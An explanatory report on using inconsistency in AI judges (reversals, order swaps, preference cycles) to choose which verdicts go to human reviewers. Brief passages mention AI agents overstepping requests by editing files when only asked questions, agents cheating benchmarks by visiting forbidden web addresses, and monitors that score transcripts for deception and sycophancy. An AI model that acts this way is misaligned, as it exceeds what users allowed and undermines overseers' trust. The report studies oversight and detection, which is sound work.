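# Using inconsistency in AI judges to decide which cases humans should review

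## What is an AI judge, and why send some of its cases to people?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the work of another AI system. Its operator gives it a question, one or more answers, and grading instructions, and it returns a verdict, which is either a score or a choice of the better answer. Developers adopted AI judges because a model can read thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few, and because much of what models write can't be checked against a single correct text. Some verdicts are wrong, but people can review only a small share of all verdicts. One proposal is to have them review cases where the same judge gives conflicting verdicts or where several judges disagree.

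AI judges work in two formats. In the first, the judge scores one answer at a time. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested a typical version, in which the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a system's answer, and gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact one. The judge scores each item twice, with the two answers in different orders, and a program averages the results. Han and colleagues ran 54 models on 1,994 items that three human experts had also scored. Of these models, 27 agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, or more closely. Other scoring tasks require finer distinctions. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge grades a student's solution to a mathematics problem, where a missing step or a case for partial credit can change the mark.

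In the second format, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The two formats can give different results. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that some judges gave two answers nearly the same score but still picked a winner when asked to choose. Comparison is useful for ranking models, because Elo, a rating method borrowed from chess, can turn many paired verdicts into a ranking. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that such rankings agree strongly with rankings by accuracy on questions with known answers. But a ranking averages over many verdicts, so it can be right even when many of them are wrong.

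AI judges are used most visibly in benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, describes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* a set of 220 professional tasks on which a panel of judges compares the files that different models produce. Another of the firm's benchmarks combines pass-or-fail checks on whether the model followed instructions with paired comparisons of analytical quality and presentation.

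A judge's score can also serve as a reward in training, where the developer adjusts a model to produce outputs that score well. Errors matter more here because, as *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) points out, training can amplify even a small systematic bias in the scores. For example, a judge that slightly overrates long answers could lead the model to write needlessly long ones.

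AI judges also help check how AI systems behave. In Petri, an open-source testing tool from the developer Anthropic, one model stages a scenario for the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other faults. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Benchmark builders also use judges to catch cheating. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes one that searches AI agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and marks the suspect runs for review. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists proposals to use judge models outside AI development to referee scientific papers, grade students, moderate hate speech and assess job applicants.

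### Scarce reviewers and the escalation rule

Human review costs far more than a second judgment from a model. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of human review at \$5 a judgment and \$50,000 for each round of evaluation, which implies 10,000 judgments per round. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paid about \$12 per 1,000 judgments from GPT-6, a leading OpenAI model, so 10,000 would cost about \$120. Human reviewers also have limited time. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents covered tens of millions of internal sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts that went to human teams.

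Some human review is meant to estimate how good a set of answers is on average. For this purpose, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that experts grade a carefully designed subsample, which then supports an estimate for the whole set. This estimate does not identify which verdicts are wrong.

An escalation rule states when to accept the judge's verdict and when to send the item elsewhere for review. Li and colleagues studied a simple one. Their first judge, JEV, is a cheap commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, with no written reasoning. The rule accepts the verdict if the highest probability reaches a cut-off and otherwise passes the item on, in their case to GPT-6 rather than a person. With a cut-off of 0.9, the rule would have accepted JEV's verdict on 3,744 of 4,850 items and passed on the other 1,106. JEV's verdicts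 were correct for 94.7% of the accepted items and 67.7% of those passed on.

An inconsistency signal would take the place of that probability. There are three main candidates:

- A reversal is a change of verdict by the same judge on the same item, either on a rerun or when the two answers swap places.
- A cycle is a set of verdicts in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that no ranking fits them all.
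- Panel disagreement occurs when several different models judge the same item and return different verdicts; evaluators often read it as a symptom of unclear grading instructions, as Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, note.

All of them are cheap to collect. An operator needs only more calls to a model, and no human labels.

### Four reasons an item may need a person

Careful people disagree about an ambiguous item even when the instructions are clear. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, give the example of toxicity, which can depend on cultural context. A remark that is friendly teasing in one community may be an insult in another, so two reviewers could give opposite verdicts on it and both be defensible.

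When an item is underspecified, the problem is in the grading instructions. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how to get to campus. One answer suggests walking or the bus and mentions cost; the other briefly recommends a single option. The rubric (the written list of criteria) rewards naming two options, mentioning cost, choosing one option and staying within twelve words, so each answer meets two of the four criteria. If the first two criteria carry 35% of the weight each and the other two 15% each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. The rubric doesn't give any weights, so a reviewer who picks a winner is making up a rule. Adding that rule to the rubric would settle every similar case.

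An adversarial item is one that someone has made or selected so that the judge gets it wrong. RM-Bench, a public test of judges, includes pairs of answers in which the wrong one is written more elaborately. Li and colleagues found that JEV chose correctly on 85.4% of pairs when both answers had the same style, but on only 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%, so how adversarial an item is depends partly on the judge.

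The remaining items are too hard for the judge. Their instructions are clear, they contain no deliberate traps, and each has a correct verdict, but the judge has to reason its way to it. JEV, for example, was right on 68.4% of logic puzzles, while GPT-6 was right on 95.9%. A stronger model may therefore be a cheaper remedy than a person, at least until the items become too hard for that model too.

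### Measuring a warning: the 10,000-answer example

Suppose an AI judge grades 10,000 answers and gets 80% right. It has made 2,000 errors, but people can review only 500 answers. That accuracy is plausible. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, the language models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 64.0% and 93.1%. On a more subjective task, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that the majority vote of several AI judges matched the majority of three experts about 69% of the time.

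*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures for any model that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of items on which the model's own output stands. Selective risk is the error rate among those items. Here the reviewers take 500 of the 10,000 cases, so coverage is 95%. How far selective risk falls depends on which 500 they review.

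| How the 500 are chosen | Errors among the 500 | Errors left in the 9,500 | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 100 | 1,900 | 20.0% |
| By a flag that is right 40% of the time | 200 | 1,800 | 18.9% |
| By a perfect flag | 500 | 1,500 | 15.8% |

Random review leaves selective risk unchanged, because the sample contains the same mix of right and wrong judgments as the rest. The 40% flag catches twice as many errors as random review, but nine in ten of the errors in the example still go unreviewed. Flags of roughly this strength do exist. OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour, although AI judges also identified the breaches.

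Even a perfect flag can't catch every error on this budget. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that when a judge has overall accuracy $a$ and coverage $c$, at most $a/c$ of its accepted verdicts can be correct, or all of them once $c$ falls to $a$. In the example, that limit is 0.80/0.95, or 84.2%. Reviewers would need at least 2,000 slots to remove every error, however good the flag is.

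The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible number of reviews. Random selection gives a flat line at 20%. With a perfect flag, the curve stays at zero up to 80% coverage, then climbs to 20% as the rule starts to accept errors. Real signals that work give curves between these two. Luo and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

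AUROC, another common summary, measures only how well a score orders the items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error by the judge has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct verdict, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC can be misleading when people can review only a small share of the items. If the 40% flag is a plain yes or no that marks exactly those 500 items, it catches 10% of the errors and 3.75% of the correct verdicts, and its AUROC is only 0.53. The flag doesn't order the other 9,500 items, which lowers its AUROC even though nobody was going to review them. A score can also have a high AUROC because it orders the middle of the list well, even if it does little to put errors in the top 500.

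### Warning scores and decision rules

AUROC and the risk-coverage curve both assess a warning score, which ranks items from most to least suspect. A decision rule then sets the cut-off for human review. The same score can be used with different rules, and a poor result may come from the score or the rule.

One kind of escalation rule fixes the threshold and lets the workload vary. When Li and colleagues fixed such a rule in advance, it escalated 25% of pairs from RewardBench, a fairly easy benchmark, and 65% of pairs from JudgeBench. A stronger model can handle that variation, but a team of reviewers with time for only 500 items cannot. The team would instead review the 500 most suspect items, whatever their scores, and accept the error rate in the rest. Conformal methods, which use human-labelled examples to set the threshold, provide a proven bound on error but give up control of the workload.

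Thresholds are also the reason that calibration alone is not enough. Luo and colleagues distinguish calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the model is right, from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If the judge in the example had reported 80% confidence on all 10,000 answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not have helped choose the 500.

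### Two tests for a signal

If the signal predicts the judge's errors, the flagged items should contain more errors than a random sample of the same size. This is the easier test to run because it needs only a set of items with trusted labels.

The other test is whether a human reviewer would do better than the judge on the items that the signal selects. In the example, the judge is right on 300 of the 500 flagged items, so reviewers have to be right more than 60% of the time. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time, whether or not the judge was right, correct 180 errors and overturn 30 correct verdicts, a net gain of 150. Reviewers who are right only 60% of the time correct 120 and overturn 120, for no net gain. This can happen because a signal may pick out items that are hard for everyone. JEV's rule shows a mild case of this, with GPT-6, a stronger judge, as the reviewer. The rule found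 items that JEV often got wrong, but on the 1,106 items below the cut-off, GPT-6 was right only 75.0% of the time, against JEV's 67.7%.

Even when a reviewer can see that something is wrong, it may be hard to fix. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, contrast a highly suspicious answer that misstates the scope of its evidence with a moderately suspicious one that contains a wrong number. The reviewer can quickly correct the number from the cited table, but the scope problem may have no single clear fix. A queue sorted only by the chance of error puts the scope problem first, even though it is harder to fix.

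Reviewers also misread instructions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a person judge 30 cases of coding agent behaviour without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. Ten of the cases were about whether an agent had edited files when the user had only asked questions, and the person disagreed with the judge on three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the person did not count as an edit. The rubric counted any change to a file, so Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts and attributed the disagreements to human error.

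## Is an AI judge more often wrong when it reverses its own verdict?

When an AI judge picks A on one run and B on another, one of the verdicts must be wrong, provided that one answer really is better. But an operator normally keeps only one verdict per item. Reversals help in choosing items for human review only if the kept verdict is wrong more often when the judge reverses than when it doesn't. How much more often depends partly on what caused the reversal.

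### Near-ties and chance

The usual starting point is a model of noisy comparison that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, $\theta$. The probability $p$ that the judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

With no gap, $p$ is 0.5 and the verdict is a coin flip. As A's lead grows, $p$ approaches 1.

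Suppose the judge compares the same pair twice, and each run independently picks A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. The verdicts differ if the judge picks A and then B, or B and then A. Each order has probability $p(1-p)$, so the two verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Strength gap | Chance of preferring A | Two runs differ | Three runs not unanimous | Ten runs not unanimous |
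|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 75% | over 99% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 96% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 31% | 72% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 14% | 38% |

Even a good judge will often reverse on near-ties, so a reversal there is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the judge.

Rerunning the judge a few times also fails to catch many of its guesses. If the judge chooses between A and B with equal probability, three runs will all pick A one time in eight and all pick B one time in eight, so they agree on a quarter of such items. An operator who accepted every unanimous verdict would accept those guesses too.

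### Reruns under fixed settings

Operators often try to remove chance by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested whether this works. Four judges on Google's cloud platform each compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, repeating every comparison ten times.

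The verdicts still varied, by very different amounts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts from chatbot users, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro differed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it reached 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another benchmark. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but suspects the way cloud servers group requests, which can alter rounding errors in the model's arithmetic.

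Over all ten runs, Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. A single rerun would have exposed only about 40% of these. Two reruns would expose about 60%, if each unstable verdict moves between two outcomes, as nearly all did.

A judge whose verdicts never change on reruns can still be a poor judge. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small open models on their own machines with random word choice turned off. When they repeated 100 comparisons, none of the four models changed a verdict. Each rerun repeated the same computation, so the reruns could not show which items were hard.

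With the temperature left at its default, reruns vary more. Yagubyan had two judges compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks 50 times each, shuffling the order of the answers between runs. The answers in each pair were deliberately similar in quality. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the judge's own majority verdict, a figure that combines chance with the effect of position. The average was 2.9% on about half the tasks and 23.6% on the others. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time, but a judge's usual verdict can still be wrong.

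### Order swaps

The order of the answers can affect a judge's verdict far more than random variation between runs. A judge that always picks the first answer, regardless of content, will return the same verdict on every rerun but reverse it whenever the answers are swapped.

Most judges have a weaker preference of this kind. In the Bradley-Terry model, it is a bonus added to the strength of whichever answer comes first. Without other noise, swapping the answers would reverse the verdict whenever the bonus was larger than the gap between them in strength. Swap reversals should therefore be most common on close pairs too, but a strongly biased judge will also reverse on pairs that are further apart.

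*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of reversal in AI judges of image editing. Each judge saw an original picture, an instruction such as removing an object, and two edited versions, and chose the better edit or called a tie. Qwen3.5 Plus reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the edits swapped places, but on only 10.5% when it received the identical request again. In a separate replication, another Qwen model reversed on 45.5% of swaps and 1.2% of reruns. Checking these judges with reruns alone would have missed most of the instability.

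How often judges reverse their verdicts when the order of the two options is swapped varies widely between judges and tasks. Li and colleagues found that JEV, the cheap commercial judge, reversed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, or about 5%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot answers that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap on an average of 31.4% of comparisons, and even the most consistent judge did so on 24.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong recent model, compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), and its verdicts on significance and clarity matched across the two orders only 72% to 76% of the time.

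Some of this variation comes from how close the answers are in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a benchmark with an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, six models of very different ability each wrote one answer to every question. In the hard version, a single model wrote all six answers, so they were closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs of answers and 25% of the hard ones, and GPT-5 Chat did so on 14% and 44%. All thirteen general-purpose models in the main comparison were less consistent on the hard version.

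### Error rates on stable and reversing pairs

Shaik and colleagues also checked whether judges are wrong more often when they reverse their verdicts. They used 534 pairs from JudgeBench, each with one correct answer. The four judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each judged every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. Depending on the judge, the verdict reversed on 31% to 50% of pairs. The verdict from the first ordering matched the reference label on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs, compared with 47% to 51% of the pairs that reversed.

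So these judges were more often wrong on pairs where they reversed, but the lower accuracy there largely follows from arithmetic. On a reversing pair, the two orders give opposite verdicts and exactly one is correct, so accuracy averaged over both orders must be 50%. Accuracy in the first order alone can differ from 50% only if the correct answer comes first more or less than half the time on those pairs. The experiment's real measurement is the accuracy on stable pairs, which was not much better than chance for these small judges.

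Reversals are of limited use for choosing which cases humans should review if the judge is only somewhat more likely to be wrong when it reverses. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 30% of pairs, and is wrong on 50% of those and 35% of the rest. Among 1,000 pairs, the 300 with reversals would contain 150 errors and the other 700 would contain 245. Reviewing all 300 would find 150 of the 395 errors, or 38%, while reviewing 300 random pairs would find about 30%. People would have to review nearly a third of the workload for a gain of eight percentage points over random selection.

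By the same arithmetic, a reversal is a stronger sign of error in a more accurate judge. If half the verdicts on reversing pairs are wrong, those pairs contain errors at $0.5/e$ times the average rate, where $e$ is the judge's overall error rate. For the weak judge just described, the ratio is 1.27. Suppose the 10,000 items in the earlier example are pairs, and at least 500 of them reverse. The judge in that example is wrong on 20% overall, so the ratio is 2.5. Filling the 500 review slots with reversing pairs would find about 250 errors, against 100 for random review. This calculation applies only to two-way choices, because a judge that gives an answer 6 on one run and 8 on another may be wrong both times.

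We can check this with stronger judges using the image-editing audit by Huang and colleagues. They report how many verdicts each judge gave in the original order, how many stayed the same when the order was swapped, and how often each set matched human preferences. From these figures, we can calculate what would happen if people reviewed every verdict that did not stay the same, including those that became ties.

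| Judge | Verdicts the swap failed to confirm | Error rate among them | Error rate among confirmed verdicts | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 44% | 9% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 46% | 11% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 34% | 7% | 52% |
| VIEScore, running on GPT-4o | 33% | 48% | 17% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 68% | 44% | 63% | 60% |

For the first four judges, swapping the order is a useful test. With GPT-5.5, reviewing the 13% of verdicts that reversed would catch 38% of the errors, about three times as many as reviewing the same number at random. The other 62% would remain, because the judge gave the same wrong verdict in both orders.

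Qwen3.5 Plus is a different case because its confirmed verdicts were wrong more often than its unconfirmed ones. Sending the unconfirmed verdicts to people would do worse than random selection, since reviewers would read 68% of the verdicts to catch 60% of the errors. An operator could not discover this from the reversals alone and would need human labels. The sensible response would be to replace this judge.

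Better judges can also be wrong in many cases where their verdicts agree across both orders. In *Rehearse* (2026), judges predicted which proposed changes to an AI research project would work before the experiments were run. The system kept a verdict only if both orders produced it, which cut the spread in measured results between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 percentage points. But when the judges had no access to the results of earlier experiments, only 79.5% of the verdicts it kept were right.

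Swapping every pair also doubles the number of judgments. Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid this by predicting reversals from a single run. They recorded the model's internal activations just before its verdict and trained a linear classifier on them. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the four judges. The classifier predicts reversals rather than errors, and it needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services do not provide.

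### Is a near-tie worth a person's time?

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that evaluators worry too much about reversals. They base this on the Bradley-Terry model, which can rank a set of answers by strength using many paired verdicts. In this model, reversing one verdict changes its log-likelihood (a measure of how well the verdict fits the ranking) by exactly the difference in strength between the two answers. When the answers are nearly tied, the change is close to zero, and such reversals tend to average out over many comparisons. When the answers are far apart in strength, a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake.

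Six small AI judges compared pairs of texts in both orders, using 200 school reading texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty and 200 student essays with human grades. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of pairs in the quarter closest in difficulty and 96% in the quarter furthest apart. All six judges were more consistent on pairs that were further apart, in both sets.

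Brocai and Becker then compared consistency with ranking accuracy across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset. The correlation was 0.90 for distant pairs, 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs together. The last two were not statistically significant. In the extreme case, Gemma 3 4B reversed on 78% of the reading pairs, yet its final ranking was about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which reversed on 22%.

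Feng and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.89, between thirteen judges' rates of inconsistent verdicts and their error rates on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known correct choices. The two results are compatible, since the thirteen judges ranged from small open models to leading commercial ones and the weakest were both inconsistent and inaccurate. A low reversal rate may help an operator choose a judge, but neither correlation shows which of that judge's verdicts are wrong and so need review.

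Brocai and Becker interpret a reversal on a close pair as a tie, because the pair was "too close to score" for the judge. If the operator only wants a ranking, recording the reversal as a tie has almost no downside and takes none of the reviewers' time.

The weak point in applying this to escalation is that a judge's behaviour depends on how close the candidates seem to the judge, which may differ from how close they are. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may look equally convincing although one is right and the other contains a fatal error. The judge will then flip between them as if they were equal, and recording a tie would give the wrong solution half the credit. This is the situation on JudgeBench. Brocai and Becker studied texts whose quality is a matter of degree, and they accept that their concern matters less for mathematics or code with an objective answer and clearly separated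 candidates.

Whether to escalate a reversed verdict depends on whether there is a correct answer for a reviewer to find. If only one answer is correct, a reversal shows that the judge can't tell which, and a person or a stronger model may be able to. If both answers are acceptable and the choice is a matter of taste, another opinion may settle little.

People are not very consistent on such pairs either. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each sampled pair to different graduate-level annotators, whose verdicts differed on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. At that rate, a typical annotator could match the majority view on at most about four in five of the hard pairs. The annotators also spent longer on the hard pairs, at 10.4 minutes each compared with 7.3 for the easy ones.

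In the 10,000-pair example, these figures reduce the benefit of review. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time would correct 225 of the 250 errors among the 500 reversing pairs and overturn 25 correct verdicts, a net gain of 200. At 80%, they would correct 200 and overturn 50, a net gain of 150. Reviewing all 500 pairs at 10.4 minutes each would take about 87 hours, which is still worthwhile if the errors matter. But the calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer. When the two responses are nearly equal in quality, much of the "correction" would replace one defensible preference with another.

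In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. They gave the same verdict on 44% of the comparisons and opposite verdicts on 10%. On the remaining 46%, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Each AI judge's verdicts were combined across both orders of presenting the ideas, with a split counted as a tie. These combined verdicts directly contradicted a person's on at most 10% of comparisons. For work of this kind, a tie is often a reasonable final verdict, and forcing a reviewer to choose would add noise.

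Before paying people to review reversed verdicts, an operator can prevent some reversals more cheaply by making the judge's criteria consistent. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1%, so some reversals come from unstable criteria and not from answers being close in quality.

For the reversals that remain, the operator can estimate how far apart the two answers are in quality, either by scoring each one separately or by comparing each with other answers. If the estimated gap is wide, the Bradley-Terry argument makes the pair a better candidate for review than an ordinary near-tie. This is an inference from the Bradley-Terry model, and none of these studies measured how many extra errors such a filter would catch.

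## Do circular preferences mark the cases a person should see?

An AI judge can contradict itself without changing a verdict. If its verdicts on three answers form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), at least one verdict is wrong, provided the answers have a true order of quality. Reruns and order swaps can miss this because they test one pair at a time.

### Counting cycles

A tournament is a set of answers to the same question in which the judge has compared every pair and picked a winner each time. With $n$ answers there are $n(n-1)/2$ verdicts and $\binom{n}{3} = n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples. Each triple either fits a ranking or forms a cycle. The item's cycle rate is the share that form cycles:

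$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of cycles}}{\binom{n}{3}}$$

Eight answers give 28 verdicts and 56 triples, so seven cycles would be a rate of 12.5%.

Each answer's number of wins is enough to count the cycles, without checking every triple. In a triple that fits a ranking, exactly one answer beats the other two. An answer with $w$ wins does this in $w(w-1)/2$ triples. Adding these numbers across all answers gives the number of triples that fit a ranking, and the rest are cycles. If four answers have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, all four triples fit a ranking. If they have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, two triples fit and the other two are cycles. The method predates AI. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) credits Kendall and Smith with introducing the count as a test of how reliable judges are in paired-comparison experiments.

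Longer loops don't have to be counted separately, because if a judge has picked a winner for every pair of answers, any longer loop includes three answers that form a loop themselves. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, also found that the rate of four-answer loops closely tracked the rate of three-answer loops.

### Noise and conflicting criteria

Some cycles arise by chance. If a judge flips a coin for each of the three pairs in a triple, there are eight equally likely sets of verdicts. Two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so it produces a cycle on 25% of triples on average.

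A good judge also produces circular preferences. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge gets each pair right 90% of the time, independently. It produces a cycle if it is wrong only about A and C (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%) or right only about A and C (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%), for a total of 9% of triples.

Noisy judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so chance cycles should be most common among answers of similar quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most frequent when all three models being compared performed similarly. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern, but its verdicts showed position bias on more than 96% of the instructions.

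Other cycles involve no noise. Suppose three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on tone, and the judge prefers whichever answer is better on more of these criteria. A beats B on accuracy and tone. B beats C on accuracy and brevity. C beats A on brevity and tone. The judge has made no mistake on any criterion, but its verdicts form a cycle and will do so every time it repeats the comparisons. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in voting in 1785.

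The instruction is at fault here because it lists criteria without weighting them. Suppose it gave three points for first place on a criterion, two for second and one for third. With equal weights, all three answers would tie at six points. If accuracy counted double, A would have nine points, B eight and C seven. Either way, each answer would have a single total, and totals can't form a cycle. Such an item is underspecified, so it should go to whoever writes the grading instructions.

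Repeating the three comparisons can help tell these two kinds of cycle apart. A judge that is guessing on all three pairs will reproduce the same cycle only one time in eight, while a cycle caused by conflicting criteria should recur. The repeats have to vary something, such as the order of the answers, because a judge with its randomness turned off will also repeat its guesses. The operator can also ask for a separate verdict on each criterion. If each criterion gives a consistent ranking but the overall verdicts still form a cycle, the likely cause is how the judge weights the criteria.

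### Do cycles concentrate in a few documents?

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted cycles for each document. They took 30 news articles, with eight machine-written summaries of each, from SummEval, a collection that includes human scores. Four judges compared every pair of summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Each judge answered every comparison three times and had to pick a winner. Each prompt named only one criterion, so conflict between listed criteria can't explain the cycles they found, although a word like "coherence" may cover several qualities.

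Overall cycle rates were low, between 0.8% and 4.1% depending on the judge and criterion, but 33% to 67% of the documents contained at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the low average hides a minority of documents on which the judge is severely inconsistent. If so, cycles would be useful for choosing which documents to send to reviewers.

The two figures don't establish this on their own, because each document has 56 triples and even rare cycles would appear in many documents if they were evenly scattered. At a cycle rate of $\rho$, the expected share of documents with at least one cycle would be $1-(1-\rho)^{56}$. The table compares that share with the results for coherence.

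| Judge | Cycle rate | Documents with a cycle, if evenly scattered | Documents with a cycle, observed | Most cycles in one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% | 17 |

Llama's cycles look evenly scattered, and no document had more than two. With only 30 documents, the gap for GPT-4o mini could easily be chance. Qwen's and Mistral's cycles are more concentrated. One document contained 17 of Mistral's cycles, about a quarter of the model's total. Those cycles make up 30% of the document's triples, where coin flips would give 25% on average. Mistral's judgments on that document were about as inconsistent as random choices, so the document is a reasonable one to send to a person.

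Even for Qwen and Mistral, the comparison somewhat overstates how concentrated the cycles are, because a single verdict can be part of several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one mistake creates six cycles, one through each summary in between. Cycles would therefore cluster in some documents even if every document were equally hard. Mistral's gap of 40 percentage points is probably too large for this to explain, but that is less certain for Qwen's.

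Flagging every document with a cycle would also be too broad. On fluency, it would select more than half of the documents for every judge. Reviewers with limited time would have to start with the documents that have the highest cycle rates.

Gupta and Kumar do not test whether a judge makes more errors on documents with more cycles, which is the most important question for escalation. They write that documents with cycles also receive wide prediction sets (wide ranges of possible scores) from their other diagnostic, but their evidence compares criteria rather than documents. One could test the question directly with SummEval's human scores by counting how many of the judge's 28 verdicts on each document contradict them, then checking whether that count rises with the cycle rate.

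Their results also show that a judge with few cycles can still rank systems very differently from people. About 96% of Mistral's triples on coherence fitted a ranking, but its overall ranking of the eight summarisation systems was almost unrelated to the human one. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07.

Position bias may also have affected the counts, since it can both create cycles and hide them. The 40,320 comparisons are just enough to ask about each pair three times, leaving none to repeat every comparison in the opposite order. If the summaries always appeared in the same sequence and a judge always chose the first of each pair, its choices would form a ranking with no cycles.

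### Cycle rates and the reliability of judges

There is more evidence on whether cycles identify unreliable judges. According to *Can LLMs Rank?*, earlier studies consistently find that cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them.

Qian and colleagues studied eight small open models. They extended the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge $k$ its own noise level, $\sigma_k$, so that the judge's probability of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

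$$p_{ij}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the strengths of the two answers. When $\sigma_k$ is large, the judge stays close to 50% even on answers that differ a lot. The method estimates the strengths and noise levels together, from the judges' own probabilities and without any human labels. Its measure of a judge's reliability is $1/\sigma_k$.

On SummEval, this measure had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human scores. Qian and colleagues don't report how freedom from cycles correlates with human agreement, but for the same eight judges, those two figures mean the correlation must be between about 0.35 and 0.95. So judges with fewer cycles did tend to agree more with people, but how strongly is unclear.

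Their cycle rate may also include some order effects. On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogues with six candidate replies each, the rate averaged 44% for engagingness. If each pair of replies had a single winner, at most 8 of the 20 triples could be cycles, or 40%. The excess suggests that some of the "cycles" are verdicts that changed when two replies swapped places. If so, part of the correlation comes from these reversals.

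The reliability measure changed the final rankings only slightly. On SummEval, weighting the judges by it raised the panel's average rank correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505. Gemma 2 9B, the best judge, reached 0.504 on its own. An operator without labels would not have known which judge was best, so the measure may be more useful for choosing a judge than for combining several.

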